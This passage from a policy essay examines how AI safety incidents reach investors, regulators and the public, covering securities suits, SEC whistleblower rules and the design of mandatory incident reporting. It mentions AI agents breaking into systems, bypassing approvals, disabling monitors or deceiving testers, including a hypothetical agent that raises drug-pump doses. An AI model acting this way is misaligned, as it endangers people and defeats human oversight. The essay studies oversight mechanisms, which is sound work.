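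The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and came mainly from scores for social matters such as data privacy. Option prices also reflected more fear of a crash at companies with weak social scores, while analysts' profit forecasts did not diverge. Ceccarelli and Wang concluded that investors wanted extra compensation for the risk of a sudden AI-related loss. They found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman in November 2023.

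This is evidence that investors think about AI risk, but not that they punish companies for incidents. ChatGPT's release affected all the companies on the same day, so any other news in those two weeks that hurt companies with low ESG scores could have caused part of the gap. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) built measures of four kinds of AI risk from financial news and found that investors priced them differently, so investors may demand a discount for one kind and ignore another.

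The effect of a single incident on share prices is hard to measure because developers often publish safety findings alongside new models, which also move prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that in the days after a leading developer's release, shares that tend to rise with AI progress outperformed those that don't by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other factors. A difference of that size could easily hide the effect of an incident worth 0.5% of a company's value.

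Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that the choice of benchmark also matters, because news about one company affects its competitors. Suppose a developer's shares fall 4% after an incident. If investors expect customers to move to its competitors, the competitors' shares might rise 2%, and a researcher using them as the benchmark would calculate an abnormal return of −6%. If investors instead fear that every developer has the same fault, the competitors' shares might fall 3%, and the abnormal return would be only −1%.

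An incident can do a lot of harm and still have little effect on the developer's share price. Suppose an incident causes $3 billion of harm, mostly to people outside the company, and investors expect the company to pay $300 million of it. The table shows how far the company's shares should fall.

| Value of the developer | If it pays $300 million | If it pays the full $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 1% | 10% |
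| $3 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

For the smaller developer, the two falls differ visibly, so a modest drop may show that investors expect others to bear most of the harm. For the larger one, both falls are too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements, so its share price would give no useful information about who will pay and would put little pressure on managers to prevent the next incident.

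### What investors sue over

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted seven AI-related class actions in American federal courts in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. All 15 of the 2026 suits included claims under the law behind Rule 10b-5, and one also included claims under Section 11, the stricter rule for registration statements.

AI-related suits made up 13% of the main category of securities class actions but accounted for 73% of the market value lost when the alleged truth came out. Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) quotes Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, on the influence of "a small number of high-impact matters". Two cases accounted for $1,235 billion of the $1,349 billion lost in all AI-related cases, measured from the highest share price during the period covered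 by each suit. These figures are falls in market value, not estimates of what the companies might have to pay.

Most of the growth in AI lawsuits seems to come from exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI washing, rather than from hidden safety problems. Insurance Journal (2025) attributed the rise in early 2025 to accusations that companies had overstated what their AI could do. SEC enforcement has focused on similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* describes several actions in 2025 over exaggerated AI capabilities. In one, the agency charged Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, with misleading investors about its AI product.

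Cornerstone sorts suits by the defendant's business, not by what it allegedly concealed, so the exact share that concern safety is unknown. Of the 72 AI-related suits it counted from 2020 to mid-2026, four were in the autonomous vehicle category, where a safety problem is most likely to be visible. None of those four were filed in 2026, when seven suits involved AI developers and five involved data centers. A suit against an AI developer could also involve a concealed danger, so four is not a full count of safety cases.

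A company worried about AI-washing suits will make more modest claims about its products, which helps investors but doesn't require it to report any incident. The risk of being sued over concealed dangers does give companies a reason to report incidents early.

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, has popularized the argument that "everything is securities fraud". When something goes wrong at a listed company, its share price falls, and lawyers look for an earlier statement that now seems too reassuring. Shareholders can then sue, even if the event mainly hurt somebody else. The company or its insurers fund any settlement, so current shareholders pay much of the compensation for former ones, while the people who were hurt get nothing from the suit. CFO Dive quotes Sasha Aganin of Cornerstone as saying that when a fast-growing company "hits a bump on the road", its shares may fall a lot and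 a class action may follow.

The usual reply is that a fall in the share price isn't enough for a suit, because investors must still prove fraud under Rule 10b-5. The numbers support this for AI. Even if each of the 72 suits had concerned a different incident, there would have been only about one suit for every 26 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, which starts four years before the count of suits. Cyber-attacks don't reliably lead to suits either. Cornerstone counted no cybersecurity class actions in the first half of 2026, for the first time since 2016.

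One reason is that lawyers look for large falls in share price. The median drop behind the suits filed in the first half of 2026 was 23%, the largest in 14 years, and few AI incidents would move a big company's shares that much. A newly listed developer is more exposed, since its share price depends heavily on expectations of growth. Courts may also be letting slightly more cases continue. NERA, a consultancy, observed a slight decline in dismissals, according to *Securities Class Action Trends* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

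Levine's argument works better as a warning about incentives than as a description of how often companies get sued. If any reassuring statement can become evidence after an accident, lawyers will advise a developer to say less about safety. Anthropic appears to share the concern. Chakravorti quotes the company warning investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

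### What employees can tell the SEC

OpenAI appears in more of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected than any listed company except Alphabet, but as a private company it files no annual reports. If OpenAI doesn't disclose an incident, its employees may be the only people who can.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from obstructing a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by using a confidentiality agreement to keep employees silent. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any reward for reporting to the agency. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

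In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. It also said it had already removed non-disparagement terms, which restrict criticism of the company, from its departure process.

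The complaint concerned the contracts rather than a particular incident, but such terms could keep many incidents hidden. An engineer who has to ask an employer for permission before calling a regulator reveals the concern to the people with the most reason to stop the call. The employer could also learn which incident was about to become public and prepare its own announcement.

Rule 21F-17 still leaves a large gap in protection for safety reports, because it covers only reports about possible violations of securities law, and a dangerous incident isn't one unless the company misled investors about it. Suppose an engineer learns that an agent nearly shut down a hospital's computers. If the company had just assured investors that its agents never exceed their permissions, the engineer could report a possible fraud to the SEC. If the company had said nothing about the subject, there might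 be no securities violation to report. SB 53 might then protect the engineer for reporting the incident to California's Attorney General, but neither that law nor Rule 21F-17 gives the engineer a general right to tell the hospital.

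## Designing mandatory AI incident reporting

Lawsuits and whistleblower rewards seldom reveal incidents that hurt nobody and cost the developer little. A mandatory reporting law might, but much depends on its details, and regulators in other industries have already made many of the possible design mistakes.

### Which events to report

A reporting rule can define events by their importance to investors, by the harm they do, or by what the AI system did. Investor materiality is the worst choice for safety, because an incident that endangers hundreds of patients may be too small to matter to a trillion-dollar company, and the company itself decides what is material. Harm is easier to establish, but a report made after harm has occurred comes too late to serve as a warning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's definition rests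 mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's clause on deceptive models covers some events before anyone is hurt. New York adopted California's definition, replacing an earlier version tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A list of reportable behaviors would suit AI better because engineers can check a log for them without having to predict lawsuits or share prices. The list could include an agent entering a computer system without authorization, disabling a monitor, copying a model's weights or carrying out an action that a person had refused. American crash reporting for automated vehicles already works similarly, since a crash counts if the system was on shortly before impact, whoever was at fault. A list will miss new kinds of failure, so the rule also needs a general clause for any other event that could have killed someone or done serious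 damage.

Near misses should be reportable, but the reports could overwhelm the regulator. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They cite a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to require companies to report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. The argument for this is that failures that look trivial individually can be serious in total.

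Suppose one developer's agents carry out 50 million tasks a day and break a limit once in every million. That makes 50 reports a day, or 18,250 a year. If each takes two hours to read, the regulator needs about 20 full-time analysts for that company alone.

A sensible compromise is to require individual reports only for events that could have caused death, injury or serious damage, and monthly totals for the rest. The totals should come with the number of tasks the agents performed, because crash counts without mileage made careful robotaxi companies look dangerous. Companies should also judge the seriousness of failures with the same cause together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms already require this. If one faulty update makes agents delete a few files at each of 300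 customers, the deletions look serious only when counted together.

Lawmakers should start with a long list of reportable events. An overly long list wastes analysts' time, but the regulator can shorten it after a year. If the list is too short, the first warning of a dangerous behavior may be an accident.

### When the deadline starts

A deadline that runs from the company's own decision, as in the SEC's cyber-attack rule and the car recall rule, lets the company postpone the report by postponing the decision. Discovery is a better starting point if the law defines it, but California's law does not. Reasonable suspicion is better still, because engineers usually suspect a problem well before they can prove it. Some early reports will turn out to be wrong, but withdrawing one is a small burden compared with leaving other users exposed for weeks.

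Under a stricter standard in American aviation, a pilot who wants protection from penalties must report within ten days of a violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it. A "should have known" test for AI would stop a company from gaining time by not reading its logs. It would also lead to arguments about what a competent company would have noticed, so it works better for deciding penalties than for setting everyday deadlines.

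Deadlines can depend on severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a range from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A short deadline is reasonable only if the first report can be incomplete. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report covers the root cause. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its models' break-ins, which it largely withdrew in September, shows why a first report should separate log evidence from staff's interpretation of it.

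Every report should also give the dates when the incident began, when staff first suspected it, when they confirmed it and when they told the people affected. Sidhu and colleagues found that the "end date" on the Commission's form could mean either the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They mention marking each date as known, estimated or unknown as one way to handle uncertainty. With these dates, researchers could measure delay directly instead of inferring it from share prices.

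### Who hears about it, and on what day

Firms should usually tell the regulator first, because it can warn other developers whose systems may have the same fault, and then tell the people at risk. State laws that required companies to notify people of data breaches modestly reduced identity theft. But customers who must act to protect themselves, for example by withdrawing an agent's permissions, should be told at the same time as the regulator.

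The public should learn of an incident on a date that the company doesn't choose. For example, the regulator could publish a short notice of each serious incident at noon on the second Tuesday after receiving the report. A company with 72 hours to file could shift publication by at most a week and couldn't pick a Friday evening. Fixed dates would also weaken the incentive to wait for a competitor to disclose first, an incentive that may have delayed car recalls. The main risk is that notices published together would each get less attention, as earnings reports do on the busiest days, but a weekly list from a handful of developers would be short.

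Publishing an incident notice can help attackers if the fault hasn't been fixed. The regulator should therefore be able to delay a notice for 30 days at a time, up to a maximum, as the Attorney General can for cyber-attacks. Without a maximum, a company could keep an incident secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

### A duty to look for incidents

Compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from searching their records, since a company that doesn't search has little to report. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the same problem in environmental law. To comply at its Texas plants, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks, which produced four to seven million data points. Looking for violations also creates files that opponents can demand in court and gives employees enough information to report the company. Firms may therefore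 look less often and less carefully than regulators would like.

Mandatory reporting rules should require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Developers would record what their agents do, scan all of those records for signs of the behaviors listed in the rules, and publish the share of agent activity that their monitoring covers. Publishing that share would also help investors judge whether a developer that reports no incidents had few of them or monitored too little to find them.

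Companies have to keep logs long enough to find incidents they missed at first. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would never have found it. A one-year minimum would have been enough. Keeping logs longer increases the risk to customers' privacy because the logs contain their data. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has disguised or combined the data, so access to old logs should be tightly limited.

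Automatic scans also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Customers and the public need a way to report what they see, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems typically require businesses to report and let everyone else do so voluntarily. Outsiders' reports can't replace the developer's own search, though, because victims may not notice a break-in, as Anthropic's July cases showed.

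### Who checks the reports

Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed that someone outside the company has to check reports against the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. The criteria for rating national systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether an official program has published conclusions about specific AI systems or organizations. Requiring publication is useful because an evaluator who is not allowed to publish gives outsiders little reason to trust the company's reports.

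Random checks of an AI developer's records would rarely find incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. If each incident occupied one run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any. Evaluators need to run their own automated search over all the records. They could also plant a few staged incidents to estimate directly how many real ones the company's monitors miss.

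The body that investigates incidents should be separate from the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws this lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are different organizations. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them. A regulator that approved a developer's safeguards may also be reluctant to conclude that they failed. The drawback is that two agencies would have to compete for the few experts who understand frontier models, many of whom already work for the developers.

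### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can reward confession without encouraging violations. Let s be the fine for a violation that the regulator discovers, p the chance that it discovers one, and r the fine for a company that reports itself. The company reports if:

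r ≤ p × s

If the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, a company that hides a violation expects to pay $200,000 on average. If the regulator charges $200,000 to companies that report themselves, they have no reason to hide violations. Deterrence is unchanged because breaking the rule costs the same on average as before, but enforcement is cheaper because the regulator has fewer companies to examine. If 200 of 1,000 companies break the rule and the regulator examines a fifth of those that haven't confessed, it makes 200 examinations without self-reporting and 160 when all 200 violators report themselves.

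Kaplow and Shavell suggested that people may still fail to report because the discount for reporting is too small, they do not know that they broke a rule, or they know that discovery is unlikely. A listed AI developer may also stay silent because reporting could reduce its market value by far more than any fine.

Suppose a developer's market value would fall by $1 billion if it announced an incident and by $5 billion if someone else uncovered it. That ratio roughly matches the average falls for disclosed and withheld cyber-attacks, though the withheld attacks may just have been worse. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $500 million plus a tenth of the fine for not reporting. That fine would have to exceed $5 billion for the company to prefer reporting, even if reporting itself carried no fine. If the chance of discovery is 25%, silence has an expected cost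 of $1.25 billion before any fine, so the company would report even without the threat of one.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is negligible in either case. Lawmakers who want serious incidents reported would therefore do better to fund searches and evaluators, which raise the chance of discovery, than to argue over the size of the fine. For minor incidents, they can keep the company's name confidential, which removes most of the harm that reporting does to the company.

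The best-studied discount is the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. A company that finds the violation some other way gets 75% off that part. In either case, the company still pays back any money it saved by breaking the rule. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify.

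Companies used the policy mostly to report paperwork violations. The table compares what they disclosed with the violations the EPA found by its usual methods from 1994 to 1999.

| Type of violation | Companies reported under the Audit Policy | EPA found by standard enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

In one EPA newsletter, 511 of the 600 violations highlighted were a single telecommunications company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA also proposed smaller fines for self-reported violations, which supports the view that they were less serious. The policy's terms explain part of this difference in seriousness, because a company with a dangerous leak may not have qualified for the self-reporting discount. An AI rule with the same exclusion would attract reports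 of late forms but few of dangerous agents. It would be better to let serious near misses qualify for the discount and exclude only deliberate violations.

Self-reporting still gave the EPA useful information. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators gave less scrutiny to companies that disclosed violations, and that those companies improved their compliance and environmental performance. But an earlier version of the study found these effects only at facilities with clean records. A regulator that relaxed inspections for every AI developer that self-reported would probably be too trusting.

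Researchers disagree on whether enforcement leads companies to report their own violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the self-disclosure policy with 551 violators that didn't, and found no evidence that inspections increased its use. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, cited earlier studies suggesting that companies disclose violations when they fear getting caught. Most of the disclosures concerned paperwork, so neither result is strong evidence of how companies would handle a serious hazard that only they knew about.

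The EPA also had trouble checking whether companies deserved the discount. Its inspector general concluded in 2022 that the agency lacked adequate controls for screening them, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

### What aviation's confidential reports can do

Aviation has a different system for people who want to report a mistake or a hazard. It began after a TWA crash in the 1970s. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots after a close call, but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to General Aviation News (2012). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program but received no reports, because pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses.

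The FAA solved this by having NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

- The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
- NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved. It publishes findings and passes urgent warnings to the FAA without names.
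- The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report or use the report to punish anyone.
- If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find the person at fault, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them with the names attached. NASA also bars the program's analysts and managers from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

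The data are useful for spotting hazards but unreliable for measuring how often they occur. The FAA warns that most reports are unverified, that many events go unreported, and that some people are more willing to report than others. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. If reports of one fault doubled, the fault might have become more common, or pilots might have become more willing to report it. A similar system for AI could reveal a new way for agents to get around approvals, but its data would not be a sound basis for ranking developers by safety.

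The aviation reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Its waiver of government penalties helps pilots, who fear losing their licenses, but would do little for engineers at an AI developer, who are more likely to fear losing their jobs or reducing the value of their shares. These engineers would need protection from their employer. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because a report about a new frontier model may point to a team of ten at one company, while an unnamed pilot could be any of thousands of people.

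*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests using standard categories instead of written narratives, with each category broad enough to contain several reports. It acknowledges that broader categories reveal less about each incident. With so few developers, some categories might have to be very broad.

Confidential reports should supplement the mandatory ones. EU aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes names, and takes a non-punitive approach, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends something similar for the AI Act. Under this system, a company would have to report a listed incident under its own name, while its engineers could separately report near misses and bad practices to a neutral body.

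### Conflicts with securities law

A confidential incident report may contain the information investors would want. No country has tested rules for AI developers that resolve this conflict, but existing rules offer several parts of a solution.

Everyone who works on a report, including officials and outside evaluators, could profit by trading before it becomes public. Filing a serious report should therefore automatically bar them from trading until the regulator publishes its notice. If the regulator published on the second Tuesday after filing, the ban would last at most two weeks, unless the regulator delayed the notice for security reasons.

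A safety report can also show that a company told investors a half-truth. Suppose a prospectus warns that an AI agent "may" exceed its permissions, but the company filed a confidential report the day before about an agent that already had. The dated report would be strong evidence that the company knew, as an internal memo was in the case over Google+. Lawyers might respond by making safety reports vague.

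Some states tried to solve a similar problem by keeping companies' environmental audits out of court. The EPA considered these laws too broad and threatened to withdraw authority from states that passed them. A narrower protection would cover engineers' early opinions about causes, but not facts or dates. The law should also require a securities lawyer to compare each report with the company's current filings within two business days, so that responsibility is clearer than it was at Flagstar.

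Warning customers creates a risk of selective disclosure. The SEC's Regulation FD mainly covers disclosures to investment professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, so a notice to a hospital's engineers would seldom break it. But a bank that uses the same agent may also trade the developer's shares, and once dozens of customers know about an incident, the news will probably leak. The developer should draft a short public notice along with its first report and publish the notice as soon as the news gets out, as European market rules already require.

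The restrictions on offers need a clear exception. Under current rules, a company with no history of incident reports has reason to stay silent in the month before it files for its first share sale. The SEC could declare that a safety notice is not an offer if it meets these conditions:

- It uses the safety regulator's form and contains only the facts that the form asks for.
- It doesn't mention the share sale, predict future performance or praise the company's safeguards.
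- The company sends the SEC a copy on the same day.

Rule 135 already lets companies announce a planned offering if they state only facts from a closed list. The exception for safety notices would not protect false statements, and the company would still have to disclose a material incident in its prospectus. The main danger is that companies would use safety notices as advertising, so the form should leave no room for them to describe how well they responded.

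### Whether the SEC should be involved at all

The argument for using the SEC is that its filings already have readers and legal force. Mines owned by listed companies became safer, relative to other mines, after Congress made those companies include existing safety records in their SEC filings. Ann Lipton, a legal scholar, thinks a system built for investors can't serve the wider public. *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) argues that regulators, employees and local communities have long depended on securities filings for a general picture of big companies, and that this picture is disappearing because companies can now grow very large without having to file. Reformers proposed disclosure for the public in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, but both efforts ended up serving investors, who were supposed to represent everyone else.

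Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, proposed that all American companies above a certain size, listed or private, publish information on matters such as working conditions, environmental impact and customer safety. Size would be measured by assets, employees and revenue, and the rule would cover OpenAI today. She also warned that people who want social information from the SEC have to present it as information about profits, which can distort what companies disclose. This warning applies well to AI incidents, since a filing that describes a near miss as a possible loss of revenue may omit who was in danger.

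The "Public Risk Statement" that Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish alongside its prospectus would be a narrower version of the same idea. He bases it partly on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. In his statement, the company would have to explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

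A periodic statement written by the company would be a poor way to report incidents, because it would arrive too late for anyone who needs to act and nobody would have checked it. It would be more useful as an annual summary of reports that a safety regulator had already received and verified.

The SEC now opposes this kind of role. In June 2026 it proposed to withdraw its 2024 climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect. *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the agency generally can't require disclosure just to promote social goals unless Congress tells it to, and that it has no expertise in climate risk. It also estimates that withdrawal would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. The same objections would apply to AI safety. SEC staff can judge whether an incident description misleads investors, but they lack the expertise to judge whether a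 model deceived its testers.

In July, Atkins went further in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. He said that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns, and spoke favorably of letting companies omit any Regulation S-K item that isn't material to them. Under that system, companies would often leave an item on AI incidents blank.

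The scope of the SEC's authority is disputed. *Human Capital Management Disclosures* (2025), by a Notre Dame law professor, reads the same statutes as giving the SEC broad authority to require disclosures "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest or to protect investors. But a rule based on a disputed reading could disappear when the SEC's leadership changes, as the climate rules show.

Some critics want the SEC to do much more than collect reports. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) asked the agency to stop the offering, but he argued mainly from the company's finances, including at least $582 billion in spending commitments it can't cancel. Finances are much closer to the SEC's expertise than model behavior is.

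The most practical arrangement is for a safety agency to collect and verify incident reports from both private and listed developers, and for Congress to require listed developers to repeat the agency's published notices in their SEC filings. The mine safety rule works this way. This arrangement would meet the objection about authority, because Congress would have given a specific instruction. The SEC would also need no technical expertise to check that a company had copied a notice correctly.

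### One near miss under two rules

Suppose a developer is due to go public on March 18, 2027. Sixty hospitals use its AI agent to manage drug pumps. On March 1, the agent bypasses an approval step at one hospital and raises the maximum dose on 40 pumps. A pharmacist notices within ten minutes, restores the settings and calls the developer. No patient is hurt.

The table shows how the incident would unfold under two hypothetical rules. The investor rule applies the SEC's cyber-attack standard to AI incidents and extends it to companies going public. The safety rule combines the choices recommended above. It requires the developer to warn customers within 48 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident and to report to the regulator within 72 hours of that same point.

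| March 2027 | Investor rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | The pharmacist calls the developer | The pharmacist calls the developer |
| Wednesday 3 | An engineer finds the bypass in the logs and tells the company's lawyers. No deadline starts | The engineer's finding starts both deadlines. The developer preserves the logs and stops staff who know from selling shares privately |
| Friday 5 | The lawyers begin to estimate the cost | The developer warns all 60 hospitals and files a first report, a day early |
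| Tuesday 9 | The lawyers ask for more information | A securities lawyer finishes comparing the report with the prospectus. The developer amends the prospectus to say that an agent has bypassed an approval |
| Tuesday 16 | Nothing happens | The regulator publishes a notice |
| Thursday 18 | Investors buy shares without knowing about the incident | Investors buy shares after the notice and the amendment |
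| Wednesday 24 | A committee decides that the incident is immaterial, so no report is due | An outside evaluator searches the logs and finds two earlier attempts at other hospitals |

The committee's decision on March 24 could be reasonable. If the hospitals bring in $20 million a year and the developer's revenue is $30 billion, losing all of them would reduce its sales by less than 0.1%. A responsible developer might still warn the other 59 hospitals in order to keep their trust, but the investor rule wouldn't require it to.

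The safety rule also has drawbacks. Suppose the engineer had misread the logs, and an administrator at the hospital had switched off the approval step by mistake. The developer would withdraw its report before publication, but the hospitals would already have spent ten hours each checking their pumps, wasting 600 hours of staff time in total. If three warnings in four were false, the hospitals would spend 2,400 hours for each real fault they learned about. That seems justified when the fault could give patients an overdose. The developer might also have to postpone its share sale if the evaluator's findings came sooner and were worse than expected.

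In this example, the process under both rules starts with the pharmacist's call. If she had restored the settings and told no one, the developer would have learned of the bypass only by searching its logs, and only the safety rule would have required that search.
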